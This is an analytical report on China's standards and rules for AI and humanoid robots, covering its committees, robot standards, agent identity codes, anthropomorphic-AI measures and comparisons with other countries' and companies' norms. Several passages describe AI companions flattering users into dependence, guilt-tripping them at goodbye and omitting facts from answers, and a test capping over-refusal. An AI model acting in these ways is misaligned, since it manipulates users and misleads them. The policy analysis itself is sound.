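Several committees, some of which compete with one another, write China's standards for AI and robots, whereas a single government department wrote the British code on connected devices. Much of what Chinese officials have announced since the end of 2025 is a plan for standards that are still unwritten.

### The standards administration and the industry ministry

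The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is part of the country's market regulator. As Clingendael explains, SAC sets the strategy, approves projects and represents China in ISO and IEC, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) represents it in the ITU. Technical committees write the standards. Company experts reportedly now do much of the drafting, but state institutions keep formal control.

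Of China's five levels of standard, national and sector standards matter most for AI. National standards can be mandatory (GB), recommended (GB/T) or guidance only (GB/Z). SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026) puts their number at more than 50,000, of which about one in 20 is mandatory. Ministries issue sector standards for particular industries, and these have all been voluntary since a legal reform in 2018.

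The main committee for AI is TC28/SC42, a subcommittee of the national committee on information technology. It mirrors the ISO/IEC subcommittee of the same number. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is affiliated with MIIT, runs the secretariats of both TC28/SC42 and TC260. TC260 is the national committee on cybersecurity, and it wrote the generative AI standard with the clause on "core socialist values".

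More than 400 people from government, universities and companies came to SC42's meetings in December 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Foreign companies rarely help draft the standards. Siemens was the only foreign company to work on the first two parts of a new national standard on large language models.

One discussion at those meetings suggests that some of the drafters believe in the first-mover argument. Experts from Alibaba Cloud had proposed a national standard on the risks of generative AI. Their draft borrowed its framework from an ISO/IEC document on the same subject, which they were also contributing to in a project that China leads. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard before the international one, partly to gain a first-mover advantage in shaping the industry at home. One of the Alibaba Cloud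 experts expected to change the technical content so much that the standard would not count as an adoption of the ISO/IEC text, although its structure would still come from there.

### The humanoid robot committee

MIIT set up a separate committee, MIIT/TC08, on 26 December 2025 to write sector standards for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls a physical body. SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* lists Xie Shaofeng, the ministry's chief engineer, as chair. The vice-chairs include Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, two leading robot makers, and the heads of state-backed robot centres in Beijing and Shanghai. The fifth vice-chair, Liang Liang, runs the committee's daily business from the Chinese Institute of Electronics, an association under the ministry.

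SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the employers of all 76 members:

| Employer | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies | 40 |
| Research institutes and associations | 21 |
| Universities | 14 |
| The ministry itself | 1 |

The companies, all Chinese-owned, include robot makers, technology groups such as Huawei and Baidu, and likely customers such as the carmaker Chery. But the committee is less independent of the state than the table suggests. Five of the 40 companies are regional robot innovation centres, including the two state-backed ones whose heads are vice-chairs. Others, such as China Mobile, are state-owned. At least 12 of the 76 members work for the ministry or for institutes and associations under it.

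SESEC expects the new committee to complicate an existing rivalry between SC42 and the ministry's own committees. SC42's parent committee has since formed a working group on embodied intelligence too. A CESI engineer, Sun Chuanxing, is a deputy secretary-general of TC08 and the main liaison with SC42's group in the field, which may reduce duplication. Still, at least three committees with overlapping subjects write China's robot standards.

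### A plan with six parts

TC08 released its "standard system" on 28 February 2026. A standard system is a plan that divides a field into subjects and identifies the standards that committees should write for each. Global Times calls this one a top-level design, under which the committee would go on to develop sector standards. It has six parts:

| Part | What its standards should cover |
|---|---|
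| Foundations | General rules and guidance for the whole field |
| Brain-like and intelligent computing | Data, and the training and use of AI models |
| Limbs and components | Torsos, arms, legs and hands, and modules for movement, sensing and communication |
| Complete machines and systems | Whole robots, their software, and how hardware and software work together |
| Applications | Development, operation and maintenance in particular settings |
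| Safety and ethics | Risks over a robot's whole life |

Ethics was a late addition to the headings. The ministry's founding plan for the committee had five parts, including safety, and mentioned ethics only as a subject for preliminary research.

More than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users took part in the work, according to SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. Robotics and Automation News (2026) gives the same number for the researchers, executives and policymakers who attended the launch, so it is not entirely clear whether the figure refers to organisations or people.

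The committee also published a first list of 52 standards to develop. None of the 14 related projects in SESEC's article on the launch was a published standard. Three drafts were out for comment, two were awaiting approval, six were still in drafting or development, two were at the research stage, and one had been cancelled. Some foreign-language coverage implied that the standards were already finished. The headline of CGTN's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) is wrong, though the article correctly describes a standard system.

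In August the ministry turned the plan into a draft national guideline, which was open for public comment for 30 days. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the draft calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and for more than 200 companies to promote and apply them. More than 100 humanoid robot standards were already in development or preliminary research in China and abroad, so the target of 100 is less demanding than it sounds.

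### The first six national standards

The market regulator announced the first six national standards for humanoid robots in October 2026. All six are recommended standards and take effect on 1 April 2027. Five form a series, with a general part followed by parts on perception, decision-making, motion control and manipulation. The sixth specifies a platform for testing robots in simulation.

Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) shows that SAC had approved this series of standards for development by April 2025. That was eight months before TC08 existed, so the standards did not grow out of the February plan. A different body, the National Technical Committee for Robot Standardization, led the work, according to Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). But some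 of the same organisations were involved. The Beijing robot centre, whose head is a vice-chair of TC08, led the drafting of the part on motion control.

E Lei, head of standards at that centre, explained the main requirements to Beijing Daily (2026). A robot must update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second, because below that rate it can hardly move properly. It must walk steadily at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground without a load. With one arm, it must succeed in at least 90 per cent of attempts to grasp a rigid object and 85 per cent for one that bends or breaks easily. E says such figures are minimums, which the drafters settled on through repeated talks with large manufacturers, start-ups and the organisations that will use the robots.

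These are almost all performance requirements, and people with different values would have little reason to disagree about them. Someone who cares more about privacy, for example, still wants a robot that can hold a cup without dropping it. Manufacturers could disagree about the required minimums, but mainly because higher ones would exclude some of their products.

The standard advises a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, half the walking speed a robot must be capable of. At the advised speed, a robot needs ten seconds to cross a five-metre room. A slow robot will probably hurt and frighten fewer people, but it will also take longer to reach someone who has fallen, so even this limit involves a value choice. Beijing Daily calls it a red line, which is rather strong for advice in a recommended standard.

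E says the authorities wanted leading companies and institutes to give the industry some direction early, whereas older industries usually began mass production first and added standards later. Early standards may still go unused. *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production* (Ma, 2026) reports that vice-minister Ke Jixin said at TC08's annual meeting in July that standards must not remain on paper. According to SESEC's overview of the Chinese system, only 55.5 per cent of the relevant organisations reportedly knew about a mandatory food safety standard more than five years after its enactment. Robot makers are few by comparison and many helped with the drafting, so they are unlikely to be unaware of the standards, but they may still ignore a recommended standard that they find inconvenient.

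### Identity codes for agents and robots

China's main interface standard for AI agents is GB/Z 185-2026, a series of guidance documents on how agents from different companies should connect. The market regulator released it on 26 June 2026 (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). Its seven parts cover general architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use.

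Those subjects roughly follow the steps of a transaction. To book a room, a traveller's agent has to find the hotel's agent, check its identity, read a description of what it can do, exchange messages with it and perhaps use the hotel's booking tool. Companies that follow the same documents should not need to build a separate connection for each partner.

Most of this is technical and value-neutral. Identity is the exception, because linking each agent's code to the person it acts for would make fraud easier to trace but anonymity harder to keep.

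The series is not binding, because GB/Z documents are the weakest type of national text. But SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* warns foreign companies against dismissing it for that reason. SAC gave the series a prominent launch. Guidance documents also increasingly lead to formal national standards and may become a basis for market access conditions. Experts at SC42's December meeting had already said that the agent documents could become recommended or even mandatory standards after a trial period.

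Robots are getting codes too. A specification on managing humanoid robots over their whole lives, which came out in the spring of 2026, gives every robot a permanent number of 29 characters. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) sets out the format:

| Characters | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country |
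| 3–6 | Company |
| 7–12 | Model |
| 13–29 | Serial number of the individual robot |

A purely domestic scheme would hardly need a country code, so the designers probably had exports or foreign participants in mind. The official reason for the numbers is liability. Yu Xiuming, a vice-president of CESI, told Economic Information Daily (2026) that batteries, moving limbs and loss of control can all cause accidents, and that the companies involved may then blame each other. A permanent number lets investigators trace a robot from the factory to the scrapyard. It could also help anyone who can search the records trace the robot's owner.

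The Beijing government says the specification makes codes compulsory for all humanoid robots, but SESEC lists it as a sector standard, which cannot be mandatory by itself. By August 2026, the platform behind the scheme had issued numbers to more than 28,000 robots (China Electronics News, 2026). Chinese companies shipped about 17,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and, according to Yicai (2026), more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, so the scheme covered roughly half of them at most.

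### What the official counts count

Chinese officials give several figures for the size of these programmes, and some of the larger ones include standards that do not exist yet.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | Target for 2026, set in 2024 | National and sector AI standards to publish |
| 344 | December 2025 | AI standards in the programme, including planned ones: 136 national and 208 sector |
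| Nearly 200 | August 2026 | "Key" AI standards that China has "formulated" |
| 52 | February 2026 | Humanoid robot standards on TC08's first list |
| At least 100 | Target for 2028 | "Key" humanoid robot standards to complete |
| 6 | October 2026 | Published national standards for humanoid robots |

The first two figures come from SESEC's report on SC42's December meetings. The programme had grown from 280 standards in July 2025 to 344 about five months later. The third figure comes from Xin Guobin, a vice-minister at MIIT, in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). If his figure covered only standards in the programme, China would have finished more than half of them by August. But Xin did not explain what makes a standard "key", and his total may include standards outside the programme.

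The totals also depend on how committees split up their standards. Each part of a series has its own project number, so the agent series probably adds seven to the total, and a series on grading the intelligence of phones, televisions and other devices adds nine. Another committee might have covered the same material in two long documents instead of 16 short ones.

### How much of it concerns behaviour

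SESEC and the Chinese press name 33 individual standards and live projects on humanoid robots and embodied intelligence. They come from all of the committees, so they are not the same set as TC08's list of 52. Sorted by the main subject of each title, they divide as follows:

| Type | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | 3 | Agent interfaces, interconnection, unique product codes |
| Performance | 11 | Perception, decision-making, motion control, manipulation, simulated tests, benchmark tests, large models, general performance, evaluation, work in substations, work in appliance factories |
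| Safety | 4 | Electrical safety, mechanical safety, two projects on trustworthiness |
| Behaviour | 1 | Ethical design |
| Construction, data and service | 14 | Six projects on data, five on systems and software, and one each on general terms, lifecycle management and after-sales service |

Another reader might classify several of these projects differently. Some of the data projects set formats and could count as interface standards, and the two trustworthiness projects may include clauses on how a robot treats people. Even if both trustworthiness projects counted as behavioural, the total would be only three out of 33. Adding the seven agent documents would raise the number of interface standards but not the number of behavioural ones. The speed limit near people shows that a performance standard can contain a behavioural clause, so this classification probably understates the number of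 behavioural clauses.

The only clearly behavioural project is among the newest. On 2 December 2026, MIIT announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots, Xinhua reported that day. There is no full draft yet, so the public comment period from 3 to 9 December is about whether to start the project. The ministry proposed eight other mandatory standards at the same time, including those on electrical and mechanical safety.

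According to Xinhua, the ethics standard would require a robot to:

- keep reminding people that it is a robot while it is switched on
- limit "excessive" emotional companionship, and never lead users into emotional dependence
- obtain the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact
- have a single control that turns off its emotional mode
- protect people automatically in private settings, and store biometric data in encrypted form
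- carry a unique code that nobody can alter

It would also require companies to delete data on time and destroy it irreversibly when they scrap a robot. The last item on the list would make an identity code compulsory, which the existing specification cannot do.

Several of these clauses contain value choices. Whoever interprets the word "excessive" will make a large one, since an isolated widower and his daughter may disagree about how much robot company is too much. The final text could still differ considerably from the plan, as it did when the rules on companion services lost their human-takeover clause.

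Other ethics work is at an even earlier stage. The August guideline calls for standards on ethical limits and on assessing the social effects of humanoid robots, but does not specify their content. Yin Chengxin of TC08's secretariat told China Electronics News that the committee would also develop mandatory safety "red lines" and build an accident database.

### Whose values the drafters represent

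In *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, Sunny Cheung (2025) argues that the committee serves the state. Cheung found that the 65 proposed members include one from a defence electronics group, several from universities with close military ties, and specialists in cryptography and industrial security. Cheung concludes that the standards will make robots suitable for both civilian and military use, and fears that exported robots will carry Chinese assumptions about surveillance.

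The affiliations are real, and a ministry official does chair the committee. But Cheung infers what the standards will contain from who employs the people who will write them, and the tallies of telecom posts have the same weakness. The requirements E Lei described would suit a warehouse at least as well as an army. The planned rule on encrypting biometric data would protect users from thieves, though it might do nothing to protect them from the state. A clause giving officials access to household robots' camera feeds, for instance, would be evidence for Cheung's prediction.

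There is more evidence that the published texts reflect the industry's interests. Companies supply over half of TC08's members, and the drafters of the first six standards settled the figures in them with manufacturers and commercial users. Yin told China Electronics News that the committee wants to be an "industry service" organisation, and that companies willingly apply standards that solve a problem, are practical and raise efficiency. Liang Liang told Global Times (2026) that standards on safety and ethics would relieve customers' worries about compliance and remove obstacles to commercialisation.

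On most clauses it would be hard to tell the state's values from the industry's, because the state wants the industry to grow. The stated goal of the 2024 guidelines that direct SC42's work is "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry" (translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The two are easier to separate where a rule would reduce companies' sales. A ban on leading users into emotional dependence would do so, since a lonely customer who depends on a robot is likely to keep paying for it. Officials will have put something ahead of the manufacturers' profits if the ban survives in a clear form, but probably not if it is reduced to a warning in the manual.

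The public has the weakest position. None of the 76 members works for a consumer group, a care home, a trade union or an organisation of older or disabled people, although care of the elderly is one of the main uses officials foresee. Their absence follows from the ministry's founding plan, which proposed to fill the committee with industry and technical experts from companies, institutes and universities.

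A European consumer organisation contributed to ETSI's standard on connected devices, which mostly concerned passwords and updates. China's committee has no equivalent contributor for machines that may lift people out of bed, so officials will need another way to find out how those people feel about being lifted. Officials could reply that they represent the public, and several of the planned ethics clauses would protect users against companies. Standards committees elsewhere also commonly have few members from outside industry.

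## The values stated in China's rules for AI behaviour, compared with those of other early writers

China's ethics standard for humanoid robots is still only a plan, but Chinese companies already work under several other texts on how AI should treat people. Most come from the Cyberspace Administration of China or from TC260, the cybersecurity committee that writes standards to go with its rules. Only some of them are binding:

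| Text | Date | Kind of document | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force August 2023 | Government rules | Yes |
| GB/T 45654-2025, on the safety of generative AI | In force November 2025 | Recommended national standard | Not by itself |
| AI ethics review measures | Spring 2026 | Government rules, on trial | Yes |
| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy document | Not directly |
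| Ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications | May 2026 | Technical reference document | No |
| Measures on anthropomorphic AI services | In force July 2026 | Government rules | Yes, with fines |
| Convention on AI agents | November 2026 | Industry pledge | No |

The rules and the standards depend on each other. Singer and Sheehan (2026) explain in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that regulators write general requirements into law and leave the definitions and tests to standards bodies. The 2023 measures required companies to uphold "core socialist values" but did not specify how to check that a model did so. TC260 supplied the tests some months later, and GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of that work. It is only a recommended standard, but one of its stated purposes is to support the registration of services that can influence public opinion, so a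 company that ignored it might struggle to register.

TC260 has also asked for proposals for a standard to accompany the measures on anthropomorphic services. The drafters will have to define emotional interaction, which is difficult because almost any chatbot will comfort a user who asks for it. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, has suggested counting a conversation as emotional if at least two of three conditions hold: the system detects the user's emotions, it adjusts its output in response, and it replies in a consistently empathetic style. A maths tutoring program that noticed a pupil's frustration and switched to easier questions would meet the first two conditions, though few people would call it a companion.

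The ethics review measures, issued by ten government departments, mainly set out a procedure. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a law firm's analysis, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the measures as turning abstract principles into steps that others can check. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and review the work, and experts must also review certain high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard, similarly gives engineers a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system, without prescribing the result. Whoever carries out procedures like these makes many of the value choices.

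TC260's ethics guidelines state only very general values. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), they emphasise human-centred development, AI for good and human leadership over AI systems, which most governments would endorse. The research institute CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, released the industry convention on 4 November, but it contains little about conduct. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, and only the one on privacy and consumer rights clearly concerns how an agent should treat its user. Most of the detailed values are therefore in the measures on anthropomorphic services and in GB/T 45654-2025.

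### Why the regulators acted

According to Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a Chinese official said the measures on anthropomorphic AI services aim to promote the services' healthy development and protect national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. These aims cover nearly everything a government might want, so they are a poor guide to its priorities.

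Singer and Sheehan explain more specifically that China has restricted minors' video gaming for years and that the measures apply the same approach to AI. Chinese policy discussions also frequently cite the case of a Florida mother who sued Character.AI and Google after her teenage son became attached to an AI character and killed himself. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body added addiction to and dependence on anthropomorphic AI to its list of AI risks.

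Some Chinese experts hope the measures will change how companies make money. Chen Liang, dean of a law school for AI, expects them to move companies away from maximising immersion and engagement, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). But Article 6 of the measures encourages companies to expand into childcare and companionship for older people, so the government does not want fewer AI companions.

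Politics was more prominent in the reasons given for the 2023 rules on generative AI. In its published answers to journalists, the Cyberspace Administration of China first listed carrying out Xi Jinping's instructions and the Party leadership's decisions, and then mentioned false information, privacy, data security and discrimination.

### Clauses most countries would accept

Much of the text would be uncontroversial abroad. Under the anthropomorphic measures, providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, and may not generate content that encourages suicide or tricks people into revealing personal information. Users can copy and delete their chat histories and leave whenever they like, and providers may not prolong a conversation to keep them. This last rule responds to a real practice, as Xin cites a 2025 Harvard Business School study of companion apps that responded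 to users' goodbyes by making them feel guilty or hinting at what they would miss.

GB/T 45654-2025 lists 31 risks, many of them familiar elsewhere, such as sex discrimination, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. It also requires companies to give users an easy way to stop them from training on what users type. For example, users should be able to reach the setting in no more than four clicks from the main screen.

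The opinions on AI agents always give the user the final say, a principle that should be similarly uncontroversial. Their official aim is the orderly growth of agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary based on Chinese press reports, explains that they distinguish decisions only the user may make, those the user may authorise and those the agent may make by itself. An agent might compare flights by itself, for instance, but need permission to pay for one. Countries will probably disagree more about which decisions belong in which category, such as whether an agent may ever choose someone's medical treatment.

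### Clauses that weigh shared values differently

Article 8 of the anthropomorphic measures bans providers from flattering users to the point of emotional dependence. Article 10 bars them from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Both articles protect adults as well as children. Most people in China and America would agree that loneliness is bad and that adults should run their own lives, but they might disagree about a 40-year-old who prefers an AI girlfriend to meeting people.

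The wording of the flattery clause is also unclear. In Latham & Watkins' English summary, the clause covers flattering users, making them dependent "and" damaging their real relationships, but Economic Information Daily has "or". If "and" is correct, the clause might not protect users who have no relationships left to damage, although they probably need it most.

California nearly adopted a similar rule. As Xin recounts, Senator Steve Padilla's original bill of January 2025 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the service more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government action, and legislators removed the clause. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which business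 groups had opposed as expensive and not clearly useful.

Xin draws a contrast between American laws that leave the relationship to the user and Chinese rules that start from the user's vulnerability. This fits the final texts, but the history of the Californian bill suggests that it is too simple. A Californian senator wanted a rule against addictive design, so the absence of one does not show that Californians reject the idea. Lobbying probably affected the outcome, and the American constitution may have too, since courts have treated computer code and some decisions about what a platform shows as protected speech. A law's text is evidence of what could pass in a particular political system, which is not quite the same as what a society values.

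China's rules on minors are stricter than California's. No provider may offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or a virtual relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other anthropomorphic service. Providers must also offer a mode for minors with time limits and reminders of reality, and let parents receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block characters and limit spending. California's law bars companions from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct, but it allows minors to have non-sexual romantic companions.

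Both approaches protect children, but the Chinese one gives more weight to protection and less to the freedom of a 17-year-old. Adults also lose some privacy under it, because a provider that has to identify minors must check or guess every user's age.

The rules for older people are mild by comparison. Article 15 requires guidance, prominent warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. An earlier draft banned imitating an older user's relatives, but the final text omits this ban. A company may therefore offer an 80-year-old widow a chatbot that talks like her late husband, as long as it avoids the practices banned for all users. People could reasonably disagree about whether this would comfort her or be cruel.

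In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the measures define vulnerable groups too crudely, use unclear concepts and leave it uncertain which companies are covered. Dong and Wang would take users' mental condition into account. This makes sense, since a severely depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful 17-year-old. But to apply such a rule, a provider would have to learn much more about its users' mental health.

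Article 13's duty to contact a suicidal user's family involves a similar conflict. Providers must protect users' privacy when identifying those at risk, but the article contains no guidance on how to do so while contacting a user's family. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, whom Singer and Sheehan cite, criticised the draft's human-takeover clause because a stranger's sudden appearance in a seemingly private exchange could make things worse. A call to the family could also make things worse, particularly if the family is part of the problem. Xin, who generally supports the measures, told Legal Affairs Reference that balancing users' autonomy against their protection remains a key question.

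### Clauses tied to China's political order

Article 8 also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's honour, violates core socialist values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Article 11 applies core socialist values to training data too. These clauses have little to do with companionship, and most repeat what Chinese internet rules already forbade.

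The core socialist values are an official list of twelve, including freedom, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. Few governments would object to these words. However, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of GB/T 45654-2025, shows what they mean in practice by listing eight risks under that heading. Inciting subversion, harming national security or the national image, and encouraging separatism are closely tied to China's political order. Many countries restrict four others, such as promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, to some degree. The eighth covers anything else that Chinese law prohibits, so its content can change without the standard being revised.

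A provider tests its model with three sets of questions:

| Question set | Minimum size | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to refuse | 500 | Refuse at least 95% |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | Refuse no more than 5% |
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | Give answers free of all 31 risks at least 90% of the time |

The questions that a model should not refuse must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", the people it honours for dying for the country. A company therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics. The model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and answer the rest without, for example, harming the national image. This could be worse for a curious user than a refusal, because a fluent answer that leaves out the main event does not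 warn the user that the subject is sensitive, as a refusal would.

The standard also requires companies to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The two can conflict on historical questions, because a historian may have good evidence for something most people have never heard of or do not believe.

The tests are less strict about any single risk than they look. The third set needs at least 50 questions on each risk under core socialist values and discrimination, but only 20 on each of the others, including danger to a person's physical or mental health. If a set of 2,000 had 20 questions on health and 50 on subversion, a model could give harmful answers to all the health questions and still score 99 per cent, or fail all the subversion questions and still score 97.5 per cent. The score therefore does not protect suicidal users or the state particularly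 well, though regulators presumably do not rely on it alone.

CSET (2025) argues that China's standards for generative AI mainly reflect the leadership's worry about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The standards' treatment of history and the political system supports this, but the content CSET describes as objectionable to the Party includes bullying, hate speech and copyright infringement, which many other governments dislike too. CSET also doubts that companies rushing to release new models will follow the standards closely.

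Other countries also regulate what people may say about history. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, and chatbot companies there have to take account of that. Under an American executive order of July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that give priority to historical accuracy and do not favour ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The Chinese rules are unusual because they protect the governing party's account of history in general and apply to services offered to the general public. The German law concerns particular crimes for which the evidence is overwhelming, and the American order covers only what the government buys.

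### The same situations in other texts

The next table compares norms for three situations. It lists laws and the Chinese standard by the date they took effect, and everything else by the date the text or feature came out. The entries for New York and California draw on Xin's comparison of the two laws.

| Situation | Date | Writer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suicidal user | May 2024 | OpenAI (company document) | Let the user feel heard and point to sources of help |
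| | September 2025 | OpenAI (product feature) | Alert the parents of teenagers with linked accounts, unless they opt out |
| | November 2025 | New York (law) | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service |
| | January 2026 | California (law) | Do the same, and publish the procedure |
| | January 2026 | Anthropic (company document) | Always point to emergency help when a life is at risk |
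| | February 2026 | IEEE 7014.1 (standard) | Steer the user towards human help |
| | July 2026 | China (law) | Intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| A dependent teenager | 2016 | BS 8611 (British standard) | Treat addiction to robots as an ethical hazard |
| | August 2023 | China (law) | Prevent over-reliance and addiction among minors |
| | February 2025 | European Union (law) | Do not exploit the vulnerabilities of a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm |
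| | October and December 2025 | OpenAI (company document) | Support real-world relationships, and avoid romantic role-play with teenagers |
| | January 2026 | California (law) | Remind minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| | July 2026 | China (law) | Provide no virtual partners or relatives, and offer time limits and parental controls |
| A question about political history | August 2023 | China (law) | Uphold core socialist values |
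| | May 2024 | OpenAI (company document) | Answer from an objective point of view |
| | November 2025 | China (standard) | Answer ordinary questions, without harming the national image |
| | January 2026 | Anthropic (company document) | Be accurate and balanced, even where the truth is unwelcome |
| | July 2026 | China (law on anthropomorphic services) | Do not promote "historical nihilism" |

The writers agree most about how to treat a suicidal user. All those in that part of the table want the system to direct the user towards help, and they disagree mainly about whether anyone else should be told. China requires the provider to contact someone, OpenAI leaves the decision to adult users and to the parents of teenagers, and the American laws require only a referral to a crisis service. The EU's AI Act has no specific rule on suicide. Its general ban on manipulative techniques that cause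 significant harm might apply to a chatbot that talked someone into suicide, but would not oblige a provider to help a user who was already suicidal.

Different people also enforce the laws. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, which goes into a suicide prevention fund. In California, injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Chinese regulators can fine a provider at most about $30,000, equal to two days of New York's maximum penalty. But they can also order the provider to stop offering the service, which most companies would fear much more. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work better for continuing harms to individuals, and detailed technical rules for larger threats, but neither approach has been tested at scale yet.

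The texts all treat dependence on AI as a concern, but they address it differently. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, advises designers to assess the risk and lets them decide how to respond. The EU's ban applies only if significant harm is likely, so it might not cover a teenager who spends every evening with a chatbot but does well at school. Anthropic's document tells Claude models not to encourage reliance that the user would reject on reflection. The test is therefore the user's own considered judgement, whereas the Chinese measures also treat damage to relationships as a reason to intervene.

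China and the companies differ most over political history. OpenAI and Anthropic both want accurate answers that describe the main views fairly. Choosing which views deserve a fair description is also a value judgement, and so is Anthropic's preference that Claude usually keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. But neither company's document protects a particular party's account of the past. The Californian and New York laws have no rule on the subject.

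### Who was first

China was the first country to regulate some aspects of AI behaviour, but not all. Even on companion chatbots, Xin credits both China and the United States with starting specialised regulation, and counts the New York and Californian laws among the first to take effect. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, calls China "the latest" jurisdiction to act.

China's planned ethics standard for humanoid robots would repeat a principle at least 16 years old, that a machine should not pass itself off as a person. A group of British researchers wrote in 2010 that it should be clear that robots are machines, and that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users. Since 2019, California has required some bots to identify themselves when they try to sell something or influence a vote.

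The British standard BS 8611 also addressed dependence, a decade before China's anthropomorphic measures. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It acted under general privacy law rather than a rule on companions. Among the texts compared here, China's was the first specific and binding ban on making users dependent, though Padilla's proposal preceded the Chinese draft by 11 months.

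The ban on virtual partners for minors has a similar history. China was the first of these writers to make such a ban law, but American senators had already proposed one in October 2025, in a bill to keep minors away from AI companions altogether. China's draft that December would have allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent, and the ban appeared only in the final text of April 2026. OpenAI was also alerting some parents about three months before China published its draft, but China was the first to make contacting a family a legal duty.

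Singapore published its framework for AI agents in January 2026, before China did. The University of Hong Kong's data protection office contrasts Singapore's bottom-up approach with the top-down Chinese opinions of May, which set priorities for 19 areas of use. China is clearly ahead on binding rules for how AI should discuss China's political system and history, though few other countries would have any reason to write such rules.

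China therefore tends to be first to write rules that are stricter or more political than other countries', and later to write those that nearly everyone agrees on. This is a problem for the first-mover argument, because other governments seem least likely to want the rules that China has the best claim to have written first. The duty to contact families may be an exception, since many societies might weigh privacy and family much as China does.

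California's law may also have influenced China's draft. Singer and Sheehan note that both require notices that the user is talking to AI, reminders to take a break and referrals for users at risk of self-harm. They think this might not be a coincidence, because Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt the parts they find useful. Concern in both places about the same suicides could also explain the similarities. If Chinese drafters did borrow from California, they kept the clauses that suited them and added their own rules on families and politics.

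## How one country's norms reach other countries

A rule can reach other countries inside a product, even if no foreign government would choose it. The premise that norms spread therefore has to cover international committees, exported robots, language models that anyone can download, and agreements between governments.

### International committees

In November 2026 Sun Wei, an official at China's market regulator, announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 are general standards on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness. The other 49 cover the use of AI in particular sectors, including smart cities, factories, logistics and water management.

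Xinhua did not report how many of the 78 are finished. In December 2025 SESEC counted six published standards that Chinese experts had led in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, the same number it reported in July. The sector standards come mostly from other committees, so the total finished is probably well above six and could be as high as 78.

It is also unclear what officials mean by "led". SESEC reports that at a briefing in November 2025, officials said China had led 1,079 international standards of all kinds over five years, but also said it had led 532. The larger figure may include unfinished projects or smaller roles.

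Few of the 78 seem to concern how AI should treat people. Xinhua names only one project individually, a guideline on the risks of generative AI that China is developing with several other countries. The regulator calls it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. ISO lists it as a committee draft, at the stage where national bodies comment. That stage began on 8 May 2026, according to ISS's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body. The guideline will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full International Standard.

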